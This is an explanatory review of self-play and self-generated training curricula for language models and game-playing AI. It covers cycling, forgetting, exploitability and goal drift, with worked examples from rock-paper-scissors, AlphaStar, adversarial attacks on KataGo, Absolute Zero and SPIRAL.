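# Cycling and goal drift in language model self-play and self-generated curricula

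## What self-play and self-generated training tasks are

Self-play trains an AI system against opponents, or on tasks, that come from the system itself or from copies of it. The method became well known through games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also used self-play to learn the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Researchers now apply it to language models. Some models play games against copies of themselves, while others write mathematics or programming problems and then learn to solve them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls both "self-play" because in each case the model "generates its own tasks or opponents".

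Training a language model to reason takes many problems with checkable answers. People write such problems slowly, and a fixed collection becomes too easy as the model improves, so having the model generate its own is attractive. In games, though, self-play has sometimes produced players that cycle through the same strategies, lose old skills or can be beaten by an unfamiliar opponent. A model that writes its own problems might also drift from the skills its designers intended. How far these risks apply to language models depends on what exactly the training loop rewards.

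### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) applies this to language models by treating the prompt as the situation, the whole completion as the action, and one prompt with one completion as a full episode. The model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible completion. Training makes completions that earn reward more likely.

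In mathematics and programming, a program can determine the reward by comparing the model's final answer with a known one or by running the model's code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training samples several answers to each of several questions, adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely, and repeats. Because the program checks only the outcome, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

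How strongly should one correct answer move the weights? *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the update is zero and the model learns nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes this problem for groups in which every attempt was wrong.

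A problem's value for training depends on its solve rate, the share of the model's attempts that pass. Lambert reports that many developers filter their problems before training and keep those that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. But the solve rate rises as the model learns, so problems that were useful early in training stop being useful later. This is the practical reason to use a system that keeps writing new problems.

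To limit how far the model drifts, training often subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was at the start of training. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to completions, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from the reference to increase its reward.

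Reasoning work often loosens or drops the KL penalty. Lambert notes that many developers dropped it as training runs grew longer and checkable rewards proved harder to game than learned ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept it but periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model, so the limit moved along with the model. Where the penalty is used, it limits how far the model's outputs move, but it doesn't measure whether the training problems still serve their purpose.

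### Competing with a copy, and writing tasks for a solver

The term "self-play" covers two different loops. In a competition loop, copies of a model play each other under fixed rules. One such system is SPIRAL, which Liu and colleagues built in 2025 and *Stratagem* (2026) describes step by step. The system picks a game, and two instances of the current model play it to the end. The game engine then determines the result and assigns +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then updates the weights that both players share, so the opponent improves whenever the learner does.

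*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a proposer–solver loop in which a proposer creates problems, a solver attempts them, and a verifier checks the answers. There is no match to win, but the proposer and solver both earn rewards, the proposer usually for problems of suitable difficulty. Its problems change over time and form the solver's curriculum. One model can act as both proposer and solver under different prompts. In R-Zero, a mathematics system from 2025, the two instead start as copies of one base model and then train separately. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero's developers found that two models worked better than one, though gains levelled off after a few rounds.

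This difference affects what can go wrong, because a proposer–solver loop changes the problems and therefore what counts as success. In a competition loop, strategies change, but the game and its rules for winning stay as the designers chose them, however many matches are played.

The mathematical guarantees differ too. In two-player games of perfect information where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can provably reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the proof does not extend to games with hidden information, or to games where the players' interests are not strictly opposed. The interests of a proposer and solver are often not strictly opposed, because a problem of middling difficulty can reward both. One exception is *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025),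 which sets the two roles against each other, with one model playing both.

The proposer–solver idea is older than its use in language models. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) had two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling one agent in a simple simulated world. Alice acted for a while and stopped. Bob then had to undo what Alice had done or, in worlds that could be reset, repeat it. Alice's reward increased with how much longer Bob took than she did, so she earned the most by setting the simplest task that Bob could not yet do. Because Alice set each task by performing it, the tasks were feasible as long as the world was reversible or could be reset.

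In a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back because long journeys never came up. A trained Alice kept making the journeys longer. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argued that, in small deterministic worlds, a Bob in equilibrium with Alice can take the quickest route between any two states. This argument does not show that training reaches the equilibrium. Held and colleagues soon objected that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that the objection required a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which they thought unlikely in practice.

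Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, extended training on self-written tasks to language models. Their model wrote programming puzzles with solutions, a Python interpreter filtered out the solutions that failed, and the model trained on the rest. Its accuracy on test puzzles more than doubled. Later systems such as R-Zero and Absolute Zero also use reward to train the proposer, which writes the tasks. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found that most of this work is in domains where answers are easy to check, such as code and mathematics.

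### One step of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

The best-known example is the Absolute Zero Reasoner, described in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A single model both proposes and solves tasks based on short Python programs. The tasks are built from triplets, each consisting of a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The developers supplied one triplet, with a function that returns its input unchanged, and the untrained model wrote an initial set of triplets from it.

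A step begins with the model proposing a program and an input. Its prompt contains six earlier triplets, drawn at random from the stock, and an instruction to write something different. Suppose it proposes the input [1, 2, 3] and a program that swaps each number in a list for another (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays 4) and adds up the results. Python runs the program and returns 4. The system rejects programs that crash, call forbidden modules, or give different outputs on two runs. This program passes, so the system adds the triplet to the stock.

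The task goes into the stock whether or not the proposer receives a reward for it. The stock supplies the examples for later prompts, so an unrewarded task can still influence what the model writes next.

The solver then sees part of a triplet and has to supply the rest. There are three types of task:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input [1, 2, 3], predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 4, find an input that produces it. The list [4] would do as well as the original, so the verifier runs the program on the solver's answer and compares outputs.
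- **Induction:** given some input–output pairs and a short description, write the program. The proposer's part here is to take a stored program and write new inputs and the description. The solver sees half of the pairs, and its program must also work on the hidden half.

The solver receives 1 for a correct solution, −0.5 for a wrong but well-formed one, and −1 for a malformed one. To set the proposer's reward, the system samples eight solver attempts at each task and rewards the proposer only if some but not all of them succeed. One update then changes the shared weights using the rewards from both roles. Zhao and colleagues compare each reward with the average for the same role and task type, which makes six averages, whereas GRPO compares it with other attempts at the same question. A task that the solver always gets right can therefore still change the weights. They also use no KL penalty.

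The main runs started from two seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. The scores are average percentages over three programming and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Programming, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 10.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 15.2 points |

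These figures were striking for 2025 because the system had practised on no mathematics problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 curated problems, averaged 41.6 in mathematics, so the figures did not show that self-made tasks beat human-made ones in that subject.

The gains also did not depend mainly on training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and relied on prompting for the proposer, the Qwen2.5-7B version averaged 45.4 overall, compared with 39.8 before training and 46.8 for the full system. Training the solver alone therefore produced about four-fifths of the improvement. Removing the earlier triplets from the proposer's prompt reduced performance more, with a drop of about five points in mathematics. These comparisons cover only one small model, and some benchmarks are so short that one more correct answer raises the score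 by more than three points.

### Cycling, forgetting, exploitation and goal drift

The troubles that self-play can run into overlap, and writers often blur them. Rock-paper-scissors is enough to separate most of them.

*Cycling* happens when a learner returns to earlier strategies or tasks even though each step looks like progress. For example, a learner that always plays rock trains against a copy of itself and discovers paper. Training against paper then leads it to scissors, and training against scissors leads it back to rock, although each version beats the one before. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) attributes cycling to self-play's assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. To detect cycling, one can play each saved version of the learner against a fixed old one and see whether wins and losses alternate. *A Comparison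 of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports this pattern for plain self-play in a variant of rock-paper-scissors, but not when the learner played opponents drawn evenly from its whole history.

A curriculum can also cycle. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes proposers that must vary their questions within each batch but not across batches. Each batch looks diverse, but the same kinds of questions return in later rounds.

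*Forgetting* is the loss of a skill, or of a strategy that worked against an old opponent, once training no longer exercises it. The sign is a falling score on a test that the system used to pass. Cycling in games usually involves some forgetting, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) mentions the two together, noting that agents that cycle may no longer play well against their own earlier versions. Forgetting can also happen without cycling. For example, a solver may lose its skill at geometry if its curriculum moves on to algebra and never returns.

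*Exploitation* concerns a policy at a single moment. A player who always chooses rock neither cycles nor forgets, but still loses every round to an opponent who plays paper. Exploitability measures how much better the best possible opponent does against a fixed strategy than it would if both sides played perfectly. The result under perfect play is called the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors that value is zero, and no strategy is more exploitable than always playing rock. Matches between identical copies can't reveal this weakness, because in a symmetric game they come out even on average however bad the strategy is. To test for it, researchers can freeze the system, train a new opponent solely to beat it, and measure how far that opponent's results exceed the value of the game. A loop in which a model writes its own tasks usually has no such value, so the term applies only loosely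 there.

*Goal drift* is the movement of training away from what its designers wanted it to achieve. The term does not imply that the model has desires. It applies first to the curriculum. For example, a proposer intended to develop broad mathematical skill may keep generating variants of one puzzle, all valid and suitably difficult. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) identifies two such hazards, invalid or uninformative problems and a solver that over-specialises in a narrow range of problems. *CompassPlay* makes the related point that a well-chosen solve rate does not establish that practising a task will help the solver with other tasks.

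The model trained on such a curriculum may also drift, but that claim needs its own evidence. Absolute Zero's curriculum consisted entirely of programming puzzles, yet the model's mathematics scores rose. A sign of drift in the model is that it keeps improving on the loop's own tasks while its score on outside problems chosen by the designers stalls or falls. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem, "frame lock-in", in which a loop is stable, honest and diverse but its objective is no longer worth pursuing. They argue that a narrowing curriculum can be detected from quantities the loop already records, whereas detecting frame lock-in requires an outside standard.

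## Cycling, forgetting and exploitation in game-playing AI

Researchers have studied cycling, forgetting and exploitation longest in games, where every match has a clear result and, if the game is small, they can calculate the best reply to a strategy. Rock-paper-scissors, which is small enough to work through by hand, shows how a learner can cycle forever while the average of everything it has played becomes very hard to beat.

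### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

When self-play cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, each new player beats its predecessor, so a training log would contain only wins. But if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, each player averages 0 against the three moves, because it beats one, draws with another and loses to the third.

The exploitability of these players never changes either. Because the game's value is 0, a player's exploitability is the best average score an opponent can get against them. Paper scores 1 against a player who always chooses rock, and the other two pure strategies are just as easy to beat, so each has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because the best reply is paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them. In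 the game's Nash equilibrium, a player chooses each move a third of the time. Every reply then wins as often as it loses, so the player's exploitability is 0.

In fictitious play, an algorithm from around 1950, each player picks the move that would have scored best against everything its opponent has played so far. If two identical players start with rock and change moves only when another would do better, they switch to paper and play it three times, until their past moves include enough paper to make scissors the better choice. They then play six rounds of scissors, nine of rock and twelve of paper, with each run three rounds longer than the last.

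| Rounds played | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | Paper |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 | Scissors |
| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 | Rock |
| 19 | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 | Paper |
| 46 | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 | Rock |
| 976 | 325, 351, 300 | 0.03 | Scissors |

The third column is for a strategy that picks a past round at random from the record and repeats its move. After 976 rounds, this strategy, called the average iterate, is close to the uniform mix. The last iterate, which is the current move, is as exploitable as it was at the start. The players have just chosen paper 75 times in a row, and anyone who noticed could have won nearly all of those rounds. A developer who trains this way and releases only the newest version therefore gets none of the average's protection against exploitation. To get that protection, the developer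 has to keep the old versions and choose among them at random.

Robinson proved in 1951 that the average reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that it may not do so in other games. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover many proposer–solver loops.

Even when the average converges, it can do so very slowly. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The example above converges at that rate, but Wang built a game with ten moves, mostly from linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, in which the error falls only as 1/t^(1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily small, even if the players never face a tie between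 moves. With an exponent of one tenth, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many rounds.

### Why self-play needs a mostly transitive game

When does beating the last opponent amount to progress? Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues answered this in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* by splitting a game into two parts. Write φ(v, w) for the score of player v against player w. A game is transitive if every player has a rating f and the score is the difference between the two ratings:

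φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

A game is cyclic if each player's scores average to zero over all possible opponents, so a player that beats some opponents loses to others. Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

Suppose three players, A, B and C, have ratings of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. On ratings alone, A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2, and A beats C by 0.4. If we add a cycle worth 0.5, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A beats B by 0.7, B beats C by 0.7, and C beats A by 0.1. If self-play starts from C and always moves to a player that beats the current one, it goes to B, then to A, and then back to C, the lowest-rated player.

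If the cycle were worth only 0.3, A would beat C by 0.1 and the climb would end at A. Self-play can therefore settle despite some cyclic structure if differences in skill outweigh it.

In a purely transitive game, the choice of opponent would hardly matter, because the player with the highest rating does best against everyone. Self-play still has a practical advantage, which is that it provides a steady training signal. Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess, convert the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning, and that probability barely changes once one side is far stronger. A learner that already wins 99.9 percent of its matches therefore gets almost no signal from the next one, but a copy of itself is always a close match. Training on this signal builds general strength only if the game is mostly transitive.

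### The shape of real games

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the amount of cycling depends on the level of play. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, stacked by strength, with the width at each height showing how many of them beat one another in loops. The bottom holds the few strategies that lose to nearly everything. The middle is wide because players of similar strength have many styles, each with its own counters. The shape narrows again near perfect play, where style matters less.

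They proved that the middle can contain enormously long cycles. Two Go players could each use their early moves to encode an identity number, placing stones only on their own half of the board. They could then play out the result agreed in advance for that pair of numbers, resigning if necessary. Half a board can encode about 1,000 bits, which is enough for a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that training would run into them.

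To study more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players per game, mostly search programs that looked different distances ahead, including some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mix among these players, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated the process on the rest. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on a 3×3 board and other real games, the largest groups were of medium strength.

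Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning with a pool of limited size. At each step, the weakest player that could beat the pool on average replaced the pool's oldest member. Small pools cycled. Above a critical size, almost every run reached the strongest players, although in an artificial, purely cyclic game no pool was large enough. They concluded that a system that starts out strong, for instance by imitating experts, needs fewer stored opponents because it begins in a narrower part of the spinning top.

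In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play. They sampled games from online databases of over a billion, grouped the players into bands by Elo rating, and calculated which bands beat which on average. They then counted loops of three bands in which each beat the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. The count peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700. In a simulation like that of Czarnecki and colleagues, learning converged only once the pool had about 50 members.

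This is weaker evidence than the size of the database suggests. Each band averages thousands of people, which hides the individual styles that the theory is about. Neighbouring bands also score so close to zero against each other that which one "beats" the other may be due to chance.

*JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). It also describes a loop among saved versions of an AlphaZero-style program, which is more directly relevant to training.

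### Choosing opponents from the past

The simplest remedy applies fictitious play to neural networks. The developer saves a copy of the learner at intervals and picks each training opponent uniformly at random from all the saved copies. Losing to an old version then lowers the learner's reward, so training favors keeping the strategies that beat old versions. As the collection grows, however, more and more matches are against early versions that the learner always beats.

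Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues set out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), choose the opponents more carefully. The algorithm starts with a single policy and repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average scores in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mix of opponents.
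3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mix. This is the "oracle" in the name.
4. Add the new policy to the store.

The algorithm's behavior depends on how it weights the stored policies. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives plain self-play, while equal weights give fictitious play. A third option is to use the Nash equilibrium of the table, which works quickly in rock-paper-scissors. If the first policy is rock, the oracle finds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the oracle then finds scissors. Once all three moves are stored, the equilibrium is the uniform mix, and the algorithm stops because no reply can gain against it. It reaches this mix with three policies, whereas fictitious play had only approached it after 976 rounds.

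In larger games, reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best reply, and the store never holds every strategy. The table also takes more matches to fill as the store grows. A store of 900 policies has about 400,000 pairings, and each needs enough matches for a reliable average.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared these choices on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. Replying to the equilibrium and replying to an equal mix did about equally well, and both beat the final product of self-play. But when they entered all of self-play's past versions as a team, the team did slightly better than the other two methods. In Blotto, at least, plain self-play had found useful strategies and then discarded them. In a related game, however, self-play remained last even with its past versions included.

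Their own variant did best in both games. It trains each policy in the equilibrium mix only against the policies that it already beats or draws with. Training rock to cope with paper makes it more like scissors, which reduces the variety in the store of policies, whereas training rock against scissors makes it a better rock. In games with many narrow tricks, however, the method fills the store with specialists whose tricks work against only one opponent.

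### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, applied these ideas on a very large scale. StarCraft II is a war game in which players build armies and see only part of what their opponent does. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a "league" of twelve learners that trained for 44 days. The learners regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which had produced almost 900 players by the end.

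Three of the learners were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races. They spent 35 percent of their matches on self-play and 50 percent on past players, favouring difficult ones. The remaining 15 percent were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and opponents that had specialised in beating them. If there were none, those matches went to self-play.

To favor difficult opponents, training gives each stored opponent a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the probability that the learner beats it and a larger p puts more emphasis on the hardest opponents. If p is 2 and the learner wins 95, 60 and 20 percent of its matches against three past players, the one it beats only 20 percent of the time gets about 80 percent of the matches, and the one it nearly always beats gets 0.3 percent. Losing to an opponent therefore brings more matches against it, whereas under an equal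 mix a learner could do well overall while ignoring a rare opponent that beat it badly.

The other nine learners looked for weaknesses. Three "main exploiters" trained to beat the current main agents and did not have to be good at anything else. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents more than 70 percent of the time, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network that imitated human players. Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. The main agents were never reset, so they had to accumulate counters to everything the exploiters found.

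Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments with one map and one race to find out which parts mattered. They measured forgetting as the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. None of the four training setups below had exploiters.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against the hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
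| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hard past ones | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, yet on average it lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. The rating alone would not have revealed this. Training only against past versions reduced forgetting but made the learner much weaker, perhaps because it met too few opponents of similar strength. Training against a mix of current and past versions gave the highest rating and the least forgetting.

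Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it further to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues by letting each use its equilibrium mix of members, with a higher score meaning that a league is harder to exploit. The league with main agents alone scored 6 percent, the one with main exploiters added scored 35 percent, and the full league scored 62 percent. The scores cover only opponents that already existed in the leagues, so a new opponent trained against the finished agent might still have beaten it.

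In the full training run, the equilibrium mix across the league put most of its weight on recent players, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign of little cycling or forgetting. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study them over many games, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches did not directly test how exploitable the agents were.

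Besides the league, AlphaStar also relied on human data to keep training on course. It began by imitating human games, was penalized for moving away from that imitation, and received extra reward for following human build orders. In the simplified setting, a learner with no human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 with all of these aids. Rock-paper-scissors needs no such aids because a learner can find every strategy by itself.

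### The attack on KataGo

Go should be a favourable case for self-play. Both players see the whole board, one player's gain is the other's loss, and programs have far surpassed human players. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play using a method like AlphaZero's. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

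To test how exploitable KataGo was, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network during search to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and then progressively stronger ones, because an untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little.

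The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by exploiting the scoring rules. KataGo would pass while the adversary's stray stones were still in its territory, the adversary would pass too, and under the computer rules KataGo scored no points for that territory. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

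They then trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a deeper flaw. It lured KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Researchers call this the "cyclic attack" because of the shape of the stones, and the name is unrelated to cycling between strategies. Training this adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

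At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games with the ring attack. More search helped KataGo only a little. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but its trick is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

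An amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. Wang and colleagues present this loop as a problem for the spinning-top account, which predicts that such loops should become rare at KataGo's level. The loop contradicts the simplest version of the account, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The looser version, which compares whole groups of strategies, allows individual upsets. But the experiments behind the account used players built from ordinary search programs, a sample unlikely to include a weak player with one trick that beats strong players. They could measure how often typical strategies form loops, but not how badly a strong player could do against its worst opponent.

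### Defences and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against the updated network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

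In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) re-examined this defence and tested two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other used a different type of network. The table lists the new attacks that beat each defence, including those of Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
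|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Ring attack | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Modified ring attack | 47% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Modified ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| More attack positions added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" ring attack | 81% | 512 |
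| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer network | Modified ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

The gift attack was the only one of Tseng and colleagues' attacks that did not use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where it then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids. The attack took 6 percent as much computation to train as the network it beat.

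Some of these attacks win less often when the defender searches more. The atari attack won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Against the December 2023 network, the modified ring attack fell from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study. The defences therefore made KataGo harder to beat, but they didn't meet the standard Tseng and colleagues had set, that KataGo should not make mistakes a human would avoid and that beating it reliably should take substantial resources.

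In the nine-round experiment, a new attacker could still exploit KataGo even though KataGo was neither cycling nor forgetting. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With a modest amount of search, each new version of KataGo typically beat that attacker and all the earlier ones, because its training data still included games from previous rounds. Even so, the atari adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, beat the final KataGo after using less than 5 percent as much computation.

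Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to block known ones. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but this would require faster ways of producing them. MADRID, a tool described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searches directly for game situations in which a policy goes wrong, without training an opponent.

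### How a superhuman player can have such weaknesses

Average strength and exploitability measure different things. Self-play rewards a program for its results in the positions that come up when it plays itself. Suppose a win scores two points more than a loss, and a flaw decides one self-play game in a million. Fixing it would raise the average score by two millionths of a point, which is too little to affect training. An opponent who can steer every game towards the flaw would lower the program's score by two points per game. Exploitability is measured against that opponent, however rarely a similar one appears in training.

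Self-play adds a further difficulty because both sides share the same misjudgement. If KataGo's network rates a ring of stones as safe, the copy playing the other side does too and is unlikely to attack it. The network therefore gets few examples from which to learn that the rating is wrong. KataGo's own predictions fit this explanation. In games that it lost to the ring attack, it typically predicted a better than 99 percent chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Search uses the same network to judge positions, which is probably why it helps much less here than in normal play.

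The proof that self-play can reach an equilibrium in games like Go applies to an idealised learner. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so a real program trains on a tiny fraction of them and has to generalise to the rest. Amateurs learn to recognise a threatened ring after seeing a few examples, while KataGo's networks failed on new variations of the pattern even after training on many.

KataGo's developer suggested that the type of network might cause the weakness. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so they might evaluate a group's safety using a local rule that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players. The original adversary beat it in 2.5 percent of games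 at 512 visits, and the retrained adversary won most of its games.

Having largely ruled out the network type, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that plays only equally strong opponents has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They acknowledge that the fault could instead lie with deep learning more generally. All the Go programs in their experiments learned through AlphaZero-style self-play, so a fairer test would be to train one in a league like AlphaStar's, or with PSRO, and then give a new adversary the same chance to beat it.

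## Language models trained by competing with copies of themselves

Language models now learn from games against copies of themselves, as KataGo did, but most developers test them differently, measuring how often the trained model beats a fixed opponent and how well it does on reasoning benchmarks. A model could do well on both and still be cycling, forgetting old strategies or carrying a weakness like KataGo's. The clearest count of cycles comes from Digital Red Queen, in which a language model writes programs that fight one another, but only the programs change from round to round while the model stays the same.

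### SPIRAL's win rates and benchmark scores

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game to improve their general reasoning, not to produce strong players. After 400 training steps, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 44.5 percent on eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, up from 34.0. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7. Models that had already had more training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a Qwen model already trained in reasoning gained 1.4.

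Liu and colleagues also trained against fixed opponents to test whether a changing opponent mattered. Training against random moves collapsed. Training against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Trained by self-play: wins against its own copy from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
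| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column don't establish that self-play kept the challenge constant and the model learning, though Liu and colleagues take them as a sign that it did. A model that improves slowly would beat its recent copy slightly more than half the time, but so would one that cycles slowly, because each version in a cycle beats the one before. A model that had stopped changing would score 50 percent, close to the last figure. The benchmark scores are better evidence of continued learning because they come from outside the games.

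Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that testing against a single fixed opponent can hide large differences in skill. They trained one specialist for each game and tested all three on Pig Dice, which none of them had practised. The specialists looked equally good against Gemini-2.0-Flash, winning 97.6, 98.8 and 98.6 percent of their games. When they played one another, the poker specialist won 91.7 percent of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1 percent.

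Liu and colleagues measured one loss of skill in SPIRAL, which came from training on uncorrected rewards. When the rules of a game favour whoever moves first, that player's moves earn positive rewards on average even when they are poor. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it before updating the weights. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 200 steps, and its benchmark average fell from 44 to 40 percent.

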